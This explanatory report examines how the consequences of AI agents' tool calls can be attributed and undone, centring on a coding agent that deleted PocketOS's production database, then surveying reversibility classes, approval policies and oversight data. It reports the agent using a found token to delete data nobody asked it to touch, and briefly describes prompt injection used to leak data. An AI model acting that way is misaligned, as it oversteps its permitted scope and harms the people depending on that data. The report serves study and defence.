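# Attributing and Reversing the Consequences of Autonomous AI Actions

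## Why actions need different rules from answers

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by making tool calls, which are requests to other software to read a file, send an email, make a payment or delete a database. It often takes many steps without a person choosing each one, whereas a chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it. AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and technical controls that companies and states apply to AI, has dealt largely with whether a model's answers are true, fair and safe to show. Once a system acts, somebody also has to establish which agent acted and for whom, what caused the effect, whether anyone can undo it, and who pays if nobody can. Work on these questions draws on software engineering, which supplies access rights, logs and backups, and on the law of contracts and damages.

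### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live database those firms relied on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The following Tuesday, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the account of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

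The two agree on most of the mechanics. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes without affecting live customers, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage volumes. The agent used it to send Railway one request to delete a volume, which held the production database. Railway's API, the interface through which other software sends it commands, required no confirmation and ran the deletion immediately, in nine seconds by Crane's count.

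The accounts differ on the backups. Crane read in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. The newest copy he could recover was three months old, and he restored it. On Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything more.

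Railway could recover the data. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite, and that the old API route had made the customer's own backups look unavailable on screen. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway restored the data about 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane that Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the data as back "apparently in full". Neither Cooper nor Abdelwahab specified which set of copies it came from. Because the repair was quick, much of the weekend's disruption seems to have come from the time Railway took to establish that it was possible.

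Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed. He blamed Railway for tokens without limits, deletion without confirmation and backups kept beside the original, and left the question of Anthropic's part for later. In the statement Leib quotes, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully empowered token, along with an old endpoint that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. Abdelwahab conceded more. He contradicts Crane by writing that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but he admits that the easiest way to create one produced the broadest kind. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. PocketOS had left a working credential where an agent could read it. Crane says little about this, except that he would never have stored the token if he had known how much access it gave.

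### Output, decision, action and consequence

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) treats a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action as separate events that need separate controls. In its example, a model outputs the text "process the refund". The decision occurs when a planning component adopts that text as its next step, and the action occurs when the software calls a payment tool with credentials that can move money.

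At PocketOS, the output was the text of a delete command. The decision was the agent software adopting that command as its next step, and the action was the authenticated request to Railway. The consequence was the resulting change in the world, including whatever other people and systems then built on it. It kept growing after the nine seconds were over, and by Saturday it included missing bookings and newer customers whom Stripe was still billing even though the restored database had no accounts for them.

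A control can also sit in the system that receives the command. Railway added one after the incident, so deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, during which the customer can cancel them. It therefore seems too strong to say, as Darapaneni and colleagues do, that a system which passes a model's text straight to a tool has no governance at all, whatever its guardrails.

The same change shows that a quality score leaves out how much harm an action does and whether it can be undone. An evaluator grading the delete command as an output would have given it a low mark, since deleting a volume is a poor remedy for a credential mismatch. The mark would have been just as low if the volume had held only test data, or if the deletion had gone through Railway's dashboard, where Abdelwahab says the 48-hour delay already applied. Whether anyone can undo a deletion depends on the receiving system,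 the surviving copies and how much time has passed, and the text under evaluation contains none of this information.

The score also does not identify who acted. Railway's API carried out the request just as it would have done for a person or a script. The token showed that the request had the authority of PocketOS's account, but not whether Crane, an employee or an agent had sent it.

An average success rate also doesn't show how serious the errors are. If an agent performs 10,000 steps a month and gets 99.9 per cent of them right, it makes ten errors. These might be ten misnamed files one month, and nine misnamed files and a deleted database the next, but the score would be the same. Better models help because they make fewer errors, which leaves fewer deletions to repair. But Crane says he was already running the most expensive model on the market, with explicit safety rules in the project's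 configuration.

In a second deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, erasing months of work and leaving the show unable to air. The two decisions look about equally bad, but PocketOS got its data back within days.

### Attribution and remedy

Someone who asks "Who did this?" may want a name, a cause, or somebody to answer for the harm. "Can you fix it?" is similarly ambiguous. The table separates the meanings and gives an invented case for each, in which it is the only one in its group present.

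| Term | Meaning | A case with this one alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Attribution** | | |
| Identification | Establishing which agent acted and which person or company stands behind it | A supplier traces a cancelled order to a particular retailer's purchasing agent. The retailer kept no record of the agent's instructions or inputs, so nobody can find the cause or fairly say whether the retailer or its software vendor should answer. |
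| Causal attribution | Establishing which step, component, instruction or omission produced the harm | A hotel discovers that hidden text on a review site made a visiting agent book every room. Nobody can trace the agent's operator or the text's author, so there is no known party whose responsibility anyone could judge. |
| Responsibility | Settling who may fairly be required to answer for the harm | A bank has promised to bear any payment its customers did not authorise. An unknown agent empties an account by unknown means, and the bank answers for it. |
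| **Remedy** | | |
| Restoration | Returning the affected thing to its state before the action | An agent overwrites a price list. The shop reloads yesterday's copy before any customer sees the wrong one. |
| Compensating action | A further action that brings about an acceptable equivalent of the earlier state | An agent orders a chair twice. The seller takes the second one back and refunds it, and both the charge and the refund stay on the books. |
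| Damages | Money paid for a harm that nobody undid or could undo | An agent emails a patient's diagnosis to a stranger. Nobody can make the stranger forget it, and the clinic pays the patient. |

The clinic's email is an irreversible action: no one can restore or offset the consequence that matters.

Identifying the agent was easy at PocketOS because Crane knew from the start which tool had been running and for whom, but the cause was harder to settle. A narrower token, a delay on API deletions or a confirmation step that the agent could not complete by itself would each probably have prevented the deletion or made it easy to cancel, so Crane and Railway could each point to a real contributing factor. Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published its reply, which lists the rules it had broken, as a confession. The reply is weak evidence of cause. *Regulating autonomous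 and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that a language model asked for its reasoning will produce a plausible explanation that need not be true. The request that Railway received is better evidence of what happened, but it doesn't show why.

The remedies addressed different parts of the damage. Railway's recovery restored the database. Crane and his customers had pieced together bookings from payment records, a compensating action that produced a workable equivalent of the lost records. Neither remedy could make up for the Saturday that the rental firms spent on emergency manual work; only damages could. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but neither his account nor Railway's mentions a payment. The timing of a remedy also affects how outsiders count the harm. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry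 in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss", which was true on Saturday but apparently no longer true by Monday.

### Accountability and the parties

After the data was recovered, it was still unclear who owed whom an explanation. In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) restates this to mean that the actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. The forum may be a court, a regulator or, less formally, a customer. Railway's post fits this description reasonably well, since it explained the company's conduct to a customer who could judge the explanation and take his business elsewhere. The agent's "confession" reads like an explanation but does not fit, because no forum can impose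 consequences on the software and the text was not an explanation from the companies behind it.

Liability is narrower because it covers only the legal duty to remedy a harm, usually by paying damages. A company can pay damages without explaining its actions, or explain them fully without owing anything.

Oversight is a control that people exercise over a system before or while it acts. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lending company whose agent proposes account freezes and other measures, while one employee reviews about three hundred proposals a day. When wrongful freezes go through, they argue, the company is still responsible for them, and the employee's approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed. They present this as a proposition and note that no court has yet divided responsibility between a company and its reviewer. Theirs seems the fairest reading, at least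 where the reviewer had neither the time nor the information to catch the error.

In this report, the developer builds the model or agent, the deployer puts it to work, and the user gives it a task. By these definitions, Anthropic and Cursor were both developers, PocketOS was the deployer, and the user was whoever at PocketOS set the staging task. Other sources use these terms differently. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for an intermediary that adapts a model for a particular purpose, which would make Cursor the deployer and PocketOS a professional user. They point out that the EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for what they call the user. The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page lists the founder himself as deployer. Anyone comparing contracts, incident reports and statutes has to check which meaning applies.

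Reed and colleagues add the recipient, a person or organisation that experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it. The rental firms and their customers were recipients. Railway fits none of these roles, although it controlled the token's scope and the delay on deletion. Reed and colleagues observe that no single actor in an AI supply chain fully understands how the system works. The PocketOS case supports this, and shows that it also applies to Railway, which is outside the chain they describe. Crane knew which data his customers depended on but not what the token could do, while Railway knew what the token could do but had no way of knowing that an agent would pick it up.

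### The claim that governance is shifting

Several writers now argue that governance is moving, or has to move, from the quality of outputs to consequences that people can attribute and reverse. Darapaneni and colleagues come closest to making this claim in full. For information that a system has acted on, they replace the usual question about accuracy with "consequence, not content", and under retention and accountability they ask for evidence and reversibility. They say that whoever is accountable for carrying out an action must show that the actor had permission and whether anyone can undo the result. They present the framework as their own synthesis and acknowledge that no standard yet defines the controls they propose.

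Hydari and Muzaffar, who study information systems, make part of this argument, focusing on attribution. An agent can make different tool calls on different runs of the same request, so they argue that responsibility must be tied to the steps it took in a particular run, and that companies must keep evidence of those steps. They also give a reason to doubt that the change is as sharp as it sounds. In auditing, they write, a conclusion without supporting documentation already has no value, and evidence and sign-off were part of the quality of the work long before AI agents.

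Reed and colleagues, writing as lawyers, argue that regulation holds people responsible for what they control, and that autonomous systems weaken that control. They therefore want regulation to reach the developers and deployers further up the chain as well as the firm that uses the agent. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, calls agentic AI "an attribution problem". He draws on remarks in September 2026 by Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, who objected to treating AI tools as independent actors. Brinsa adds that no rule, statute or court holding backs those remarks.

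The case for reversibility comes partly from companies that run the systems agents act on. Abdelwahab writes that destructive actions should have undo paths. Railway had an obvious commercial reason to publish that sentence that week, though it also changed its API to match. Most of this argument is about what governance ought to do, not whether companies and regulators are doing it. PocketOS offers one example of what a company did in practice. The provider already had a safeguard on its dashboard but extended it to its API only after a customer's database was lost.

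## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

The first task for a company deploying an agent is to list every action the agent's credentials permit and determine whether each can be undone. Such a list could have shown PocketOS that Railway's API deleted volumes immediately. The company has to make the list before the agent starts, because a deletion that takes nine seconds leaves no time to look up a backup policy. Listing permissions alone is not enough, because Crane's token let its holder wipe a volume as freely as add a web domain.

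### Three conditions and five classes

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) treat an action as exactly restorable only if three conditions hold. A full record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand. The party that acted must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

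The PocketOS deletion failed the second and third conditions, even though the data later came back. Only Railway could reach the surviving copy, and the missing bookings had already disrupted the rental firms and their customers.

Waghmare and Sufi build five classes from these conditions. The table gives their criteria and suggested rule for each class, with invented examples.

| Class | Criterion | Example | Suggested rule |
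|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Looking up a booking | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Booking a hotel room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use an approved budget |
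| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Deleting a database that only the hosting company can restore | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the consequence | Emailing a client list to a stranger | Never act alone |

A person may still authorise an R4 action. If an action has several effects, the worst one sets the class, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. The class describes a call that works as intended, so it leaves out the chance that the tool malfunctions.

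On these criteria, the PocketOS deletion was R3, because recovery needed Railway's staff. Crane, who could see only a three-month-old copy, would have had to rate it R4. Railway's new delay probably makes the same command R1 while the customer can still cancel it. An action's class therefore depends on the setting and the party, and can't be determined from the word "delete" alone.

### Four hard cases

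Suppose an agent publishes the wrong price list on a company's public page and deletes the post ten minutes later. This restores the page, but readers may have copied the prices or placed orders. Waghmare and Sufi rate intended delivery to outsiders as R4 whether or not the post has a delete button. They are more lenient about incidental notices, such as the emails that calendar software sends to guests when an agent moves a meeting. They rate that action by whether someone can restore the calendar entry. They concede that the boundary between intended delivery and incidental notices needs clearer guidance, and that a reviewer who counts every notification will rate many actions higher.

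A private file edit can be R1, but only if the software confirms before the edit that it has saved a copy. If the copying fails, the action falls back to its underlying class. The rating can also go out of date. If a colleague later adds a paragraph to the file, restoring the old copy erases the colleague's work too, as Waghmare and Sufi confirmed in recovery experiments.

The class of a database call can depend on its arguments, the details supplied with the call. A tool that runs SQL, the standard language for database commands, may accept both a command that looks up one booking and a command that erases all of them. Waghmare and Sufi first assign such a tool the class of its broadest effect, then use rules to lower the class for narrow forms of command that somebody has identified as harmless. Beginning with SELECT, the word that opens a lookup, doesn't by itself qualify a command, because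 a lookup can call a function that changes data. Their software applied the rules as written in all 738 checks, but they had derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the checks can't show that the rules are right.

The hardest case is a read that does no harm until later. Reading a customer's file changes nothing and rates R0, but an agent that has read the file can then leak its contents by fetching a web page, which also looks like a read. The agent can put the contents into the web address it requests, and whoever runs that site then has them. An attacker can cause this by hiding instructions in a page or email that the agent reads, because language models cannot reliably tell such text from their user's instructions.

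The risk of a tool that searches emails depends on what other tools the agent has, according to the blog of the project behind MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Waghmare and Sufi address this with a session guard. Once an agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. A company that uses this guard can't fix the class of every call in advance, only the rules for how earlier calls change the class of later ones.

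### What the registry and its tests measure

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. They rated 333 tools R0 (no effect), 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4 (irreversible). About a fifth of all the tools are rated irreversible, as are more than half of the 203 that have any effect. They wrote these draft labels with AI assistance. Because the figures count tools rather than calls, they don't show how often working agents do something irreversible. A general SQL tool is classed by its broadest effect even if an agent uses it only for lookups, and a tool that no agent ever calls counts as much as one in constant use.

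MCP servers can already label their tools in a similar way, using four optional hints that cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. A tool without hints counts as the worst case on all four. According to Model Context Protocol, a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files, so software should not trust hints from an unknown server.

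For the 481 tools whose hints they could verify, Waghmare and Sufi took the hints at face value and translated them into their own classes. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 tools. Some of these differences were unavoidable, since no combination of hints translates into R2. Others matter more, such as the ten tools that are read-only according to their hints but irreversible according to the registry. If a company required approval from R2 upwards, switching from the registry to the hints would remove that requirement for 20 tools and add it for 41. A company's choice of labels would therefore change what its agents may do without approval, though the comparison doesn't show which label is correct.

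The closest thing to a check on the registry is Sufi's own review of 150 tools. He rated 148 of them and matched the registry on 75, rating 67 higher and six lower. For 139 of the ratings, he approved an AI's proposals in batches, so the matches don't show agreement between independent judges. The match rate also doesn't measure accuracy, and the choice of sample lowers it. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, where disagreement was common, but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, where he agreed on 28 of 34. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise the match rate to roughly 74 per cent.

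The result for R1 is more worrying than the overall figure. Of the 31 tools that the registry labelled restorable, Sufi kept one at R1 and raised the other 30. Waghmare and Sufi trace the review's differences partly to assumptions about who might have observed a change and who could carry out the recovery, which are the second and third conditions for exact restoration. R1 is also the only class in which an agent may change something and report it afterwards, so a company that borrows these labels should check R1 first.

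The last test used 2,158 recorded runs of an older Anthropic model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two public test suites. In 949 of them the testers had planted hostile instructions. Waghmare and Sufi worked out where different policies would have paused for approval. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and they could trace 29 of those successes to a particular action. The session guard would have paused at all 29 actions, and a simpler policy that requires approval before every write would have paused at 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have paused 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler policy.

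The 29 out of 29 figure is not a prevention rate, because the recorded agents ran without the guard. Nobody knows whether a person would have refused the request or what the agent would have tried next. All eleven extra catches occurred in one simulated Slack workspace, and they depend on treating a web fetch as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi treated it as an ordinary read, the count fell back to 18. The replay also doesn't show that finer classes reduce interruptions, at least with this guard.

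### Grading a whole task, or searching for a way back

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, grade the reversibility of a whole task. They argue that when users change their minds while an agent is working, even a very good planner cannot adapt efficiently if the agent has already done things it can't take back. They sort tools into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. They use "idempotent" for actions that change nothing. In the MCP hint, the word has its ordinary meaning, that repeating a call has no further effect. Deleting a file fits that definition, because deleting it again changes nothing more. Anyone who combines the two schemes could therefore classify a deletion as a harmless read.

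Their reversibility ratio for a task T is:

ρ(T) = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ (all tools available for T)

One of the test tasks is planning an event in fifteen steps. Eight steps are searches or drafts, five are messages and bookings that the agent can compensate for, and two are payments that it can't reverse. If each step has its own tool, the ratio is 8/15, or 0.53. Removing both payment tools raises it to 8/13, or 0.62. Adding ten more search tools to the original set instead raises it to 18/25, or 0.72, although the agent can still make both payments.

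The ratio helps compare two designs of the same task, but a designer can easily raise it without making the design better in practice. Zhai and colleagues also use it to predict that a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs. This follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. Fifteen steps with the event-planning tools should contain at least seven such actions on average, but an agent that spends all fifteen searching for venues takes none.

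Their experiments support the general idea better than the exact number. Using simulated tools, they compared an agent whose instructions changed midway with one that had the final instructions from the start. On a five-point quality scale, the gap was 0.19 when every tool was harmless or reversible. It rose to 0.77 at a ratio of 0.75, then fell to 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25. (The paper's text gives 0.87 for the lowest ratio, which doesn't match its table.) Whether an agent has any tools with hard-to-undo effects seems to matter more than how many it has.

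Before each change an agent makes, the software in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the current state from the database and the agent's earlier calls, then checks a handwritten rulebook for a sequence of calls that would undo the change. The rulebook covers exact inverses, actions that are reversible only while some condition holds, and compensating actions that still leave a loss. It scores actions zero if they permanently use something up or have an effect outside the system.

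Each step in the sequence gets a score between 0 and 1, and the sequence takes the lowest of these scores. The score for a compensating action is the rulebook author's confidence in it multiplied by the fraction left after the loss. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 5 per cent, the score is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, which is above the 0.80 cutoff. With a loss of 20 per cent, the score is 0.72, and the software refuses the call. In the airline rulebook, rebooking after a cancellation counts only as compensation, because the passenger gets a new reservation number.

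Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service with six models in three industries. Average task scores improved in eight of the eighteen combinations. For airlines, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest scored lower than before. In retail, five of the six models did worse. The actions the software blocked most often in retail were returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which a customer may well have asked for.

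One variant casts doubt on whether the search itself helped. The airline rulebook has no exact inverses, so when Kang and colleagues allowed only those, the software refused nearly every change. The tested model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full rulebook. The airline gains may therefore come from making a weak agent do less. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a task score does not measure prevented harm. They also did not test the undo sequences by running them. POLAR does give a reason for each refusal, which a person can check against the rulebook.

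The schemes disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, since the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi rate intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible, and POLAR's rulebook gives an emailed certificate a score of zero. It seems better to judge an email by its content, because a correction can make up for a wrong meeting time if it arrives before the meeting, but not for a disclosed diagnosis.

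### Older versions of the idea

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, asked which actions can be undone long before language models could call tools. Eiter, Erdem and Faber studied "reverse plans" in 2008. In this field, a state of the world is a set of facts, and an action adds or removes facts. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) calls an action uniformly reversible if one fixed sequence of actions restores the original state, whichever permitted state that was.

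Their simplest example has a single fact, which one action removes and another adds. The fact could be that a light is on. An agent can only switch off a light that is on, so switching it on again always restores the original state. But if the action is "make sure the light is on", switching the light off afterwards restores the original state only if the light was off before. No single sequence of actions works for both starting states, so undoing the action requires knowing whether the light was already on. This is the reason for Waghmare and Sufi's first condition. If the light is always off beforehand, though, the same action is uniformly reversible, so reversibility also depends on which starting states are possible.

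Faber and colleagues note that deciding whether an action can be undone by a plan of manageable length is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast general method for it. That helps explain why practical systems rely on handwritten labels and rulebooks. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) describes software meant to avoid handwriting them. It learns from the order of events. If two events always occur in the same order, there is probably an irreversible step between them.

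Economists came to study irreversibility because of what can be lost by acting too early. Arrow and Fisher argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. Fisher restated the model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) as a choice to develop or preserve a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent. The owner doesn't know what preservation will be worth in the second period, but will find out before that period begins.

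Suppose development will be worth 60 in the second period, and preservation either 100 or nothing with equal chances. An owner who goes by averages compares 60 with 50 and develops now. An owner who waits can preserve the land if it turns out to be worth 100 and develop it otherwise, which is worth 80 on average. The difference of 20 is the option value:

option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

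Here B₀ and B₁ are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, and E is the average over what the owner may learn. In this example, developing at once makes sense only if it adds more than 20 in first-period benefit. The OECD calls the same quantity quasi-option value and describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Fisher stresses that waiting has this value only because the owner learns something in the meantime. The same applies to delaying an agent's action. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, protects only customers who look at the list of pending deletions.

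### Reversibility and severity

How much harm an action can do is separate from whether it can be undone. Suppose an agent working on a hospital's draft treatment protocol changes a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams. The edit is R1 because the hospital can restore the earlier version from its files and nobody has yet acted on the draft, but it could kill someone if no one notices it before the protocol reaches the wards. Suppose another agent sends a supplier the same thank-you note twice. The second note is R4 because nobody can unsend it, though it does almost no harm.

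Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) met this problem in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, where they designed penalties to discourage software agents from causing needless damage. A penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return to the earlier state is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, so an agent that has already broken one has no reason to spare the rest. A flat ban on irreversible actions also fails, because an agent asked to make an omelette has to break eggs.

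Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state, compared with doing nothing. The penalty is the average of these losses. For example, eight of ten possible states might be reachable if the agent did nothing. If it breaks one vase and seven of those eight remain reachable, the penalty is 0.1. If it breaks many and only two remain reachable, the penalty is 0.6. Each state has equal weight regardless of its value, so losing a state in which a patient recovers counts the same as losing one in which a vase is intact.

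*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) combines reversibility and consequence in a single scale of twelve classes. Reading records is A1, drafting for a person is A3, moving funds is A9, filing a report with a regulator is A10, and creating further agents or giving them credentials is A12. A single scale may work tolerably well in a bank, where many of the irreversible actions also have serious consequences. But it puts a transfer of one pound in the same class as a transfer of a million, and a bank will want to treat them differently.

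Waghmare and Sufi do not use severity to define their classes, and they warn that reversibility cannot replace it, but the rules they suggest for each class depend on reversibility alone. An agent that followed only these rules could change a dose and report it afterwards, but would need permission to send a thank-you note.

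## Deciding which actions a person must approve

A company that knows which of its agent's actions are irreversible must still decide how to respond when the agent attempts one. The familiar choice is to ask a person to approve the action, but the company could also forbid it, require independent evidence, delay it, cap its size, or allow it and monitor it. The table applies all six options to a hypothetical agent that pays a furniture maker's suppliers.

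| Choice | Rule for the paying agent | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid | It may never change a supplier's bank details | Works at any speed and needs nobody's attention | Blocks legitimate changes too, so a person must make them |
| Ask a person | A manager approves the first payment to a new supplier | The manager may know something that no rule covers | The manager may approve without looking |
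| Require evidence | The warehouse system must confirm delivery | Rests on facts, not on the agent's account of them | Somebody has to build and protect the sources |
| Delay | Payments leave after 24 hours | Leaves time to cancel | Helps only if someone looks in time |
| Cap the size | At most £500 a payment and £2,000 a day | Limits the loss even when other checks fail | Does nothing for harms without an amount, such as a disclosed secret |
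| Allow and watch | Repeat payments go out and a clerk reads the list | Doesn't slow the work | Often finds a mistake only after the money has gone |

Severity matters as well as reversibility, so the duplicate thank-you note can go out without a check, but the change of dose needs one. A company can also combine the choices. With both caps in the table, a faulty agent can send at most £2,000 in a day, whereas a cap on single payments alone would let it send £500 fifty times.

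Asking a person is also slow. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that 80 per cent of delays in sessions with Anthropic's Claude come from agents waiting for human input. Even non-technical staff at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). A company therefore has to choose what it asks people about.

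### How often people are involved now

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Claude classified each call from its context. By these estimates, 80 per cent of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73 per cent had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

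People were involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

The researchers could study directly how oversight varied with users' experience in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where they could follow whole sessions. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent (a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops). Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving steps to monitoring the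 work. That is plausible, but these users may also set harder tasks that need more correction, and 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The 73 per cent is an upper bound. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right in reporting that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A person's involvement also doesn't mean that they approved the call in question. The 0.8 per cent could be too high or too low, because a delete command looks the same whether or not the receiving system keeps a copy. Claude also could not reliably tell real actions from tests. The sample covers one provider, nearly half of it is software engineering, and long tasks with many calls count more than short ones.

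Anthropic does not seem to have repeated the count of irreversible calls, but it has published newer figures on Claude Code. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off. In February, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. Since 14 August, new sessions on several plans have started in a mode where software does most of the approving.

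A share of 0.8 per cent sounds small, but an agent can make hundreds of calls in one run. If each call had that chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 200 calls would be:

1 − (1 − 0.008)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

Calls in a real run are not independent. An agent that emails one customer will often email more, and an agent that only edits code may email nobody. If runs have the same mix of calls as Anthropic's sample, a run of 200 calls contains 1.6 irreversible ones on average, whether or not the calls are independent. But only one run in ten contains any if the irreversible calls come in batches of sixteen, while every run does if they are spread evenly.

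The 80 per cent figure is therefore not a forecast for any particular agent. But the calculation shows that a long task can be likely to include an irreversible action even when the rate per call is low, so a company should count these actions per task. It also suggests that requiring approval only for irreversible actions could be manageable, at one or two prompts in a run of 200 calls, provided the software can recognise them.

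### Requiring evidence for a payment

A manager asked to approve a payment may not know whether the goods arrived. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that before an action can happen, sources that have the relevant information should confirm that its conditions are met. The proposal is modelled on how institutions treat doctors. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but prescribing a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence. Likewise, the agent can plan freely but cannot carry out designated high-risk actions itself. A separate program, the hub, controls those actions.

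Salfeld-Nebgen's examples are software releases and prescriptions, but a payment would work the same way. Suppose the furniture maker has replaced its caps with this system, and the agent wants to pay a timber supplier £4,800.

1. The agent declares the payment, giving the invoice, the amount and the account. The hub issues a random identifier for this request and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent takes the identifier to four services. The purchasing system confirms the order and its price, the warehouse system confirms delivery, the supplier register confirms the account number, and the ledger confirms that the invoice is unpaid.
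3. Each service signs its answer cryptographically, together with its own name, the identifier and an expiry time, perhaps five minutes away. The agent carries the answers but can't forge or alter them, because it doesn't hold the signing keys.
4. The hub checks every signature, confirms that the identifiers match, and rejects the request if an answer is missing or has expired.
5. The hub applies a rule that the company wrote beforehand. It pays only if the invoice matches the order, the timber has arrived, the account is the registered one and the invoice is unpaid. It refuses everything else.
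6. The hub makes the payment, or gives the agent a permission narrow enough for this payment only. It stores the decision and the evidence in a log where each entry depends on earlier ones, so that later tampering shows.
7. The hub issues a signed receipt, which can serve as evidence for a later action, such as closing the order.

If a forged email had persuaded the agent to use a fraudster's account, the account would not match the register and the payment would fail. A manager who saw a prompt with the right supplier and amount might well have approved it. But the declared request has to fix the account and the amount, or the agent could collect evidence for one payment and make another.

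Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signature proves only that a service gave an answer. If the fraudster has already changed the supplier register, every check passes. Facts can also change between the check and the payment. Two requests to pay the same invoice, made within the same five minutes, could both carry a valid statement that it is unpaid, so the hub should check the ledger again just before paying. Collecting evidence from several services may also take more time and engineering work than routine actions justify.

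The agent must also have no other way to act. A hub for deletions would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent could read a file containing a working token. Salfeld-Nebgen offers a proof of concept and worked examples but no trial, so nobody knows how much harm the model would prevent in practice.

### What people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company's August article gives a figure of 97 per cent. Most commands are harmless, so a high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they judge a whole plan more critically than a single command.

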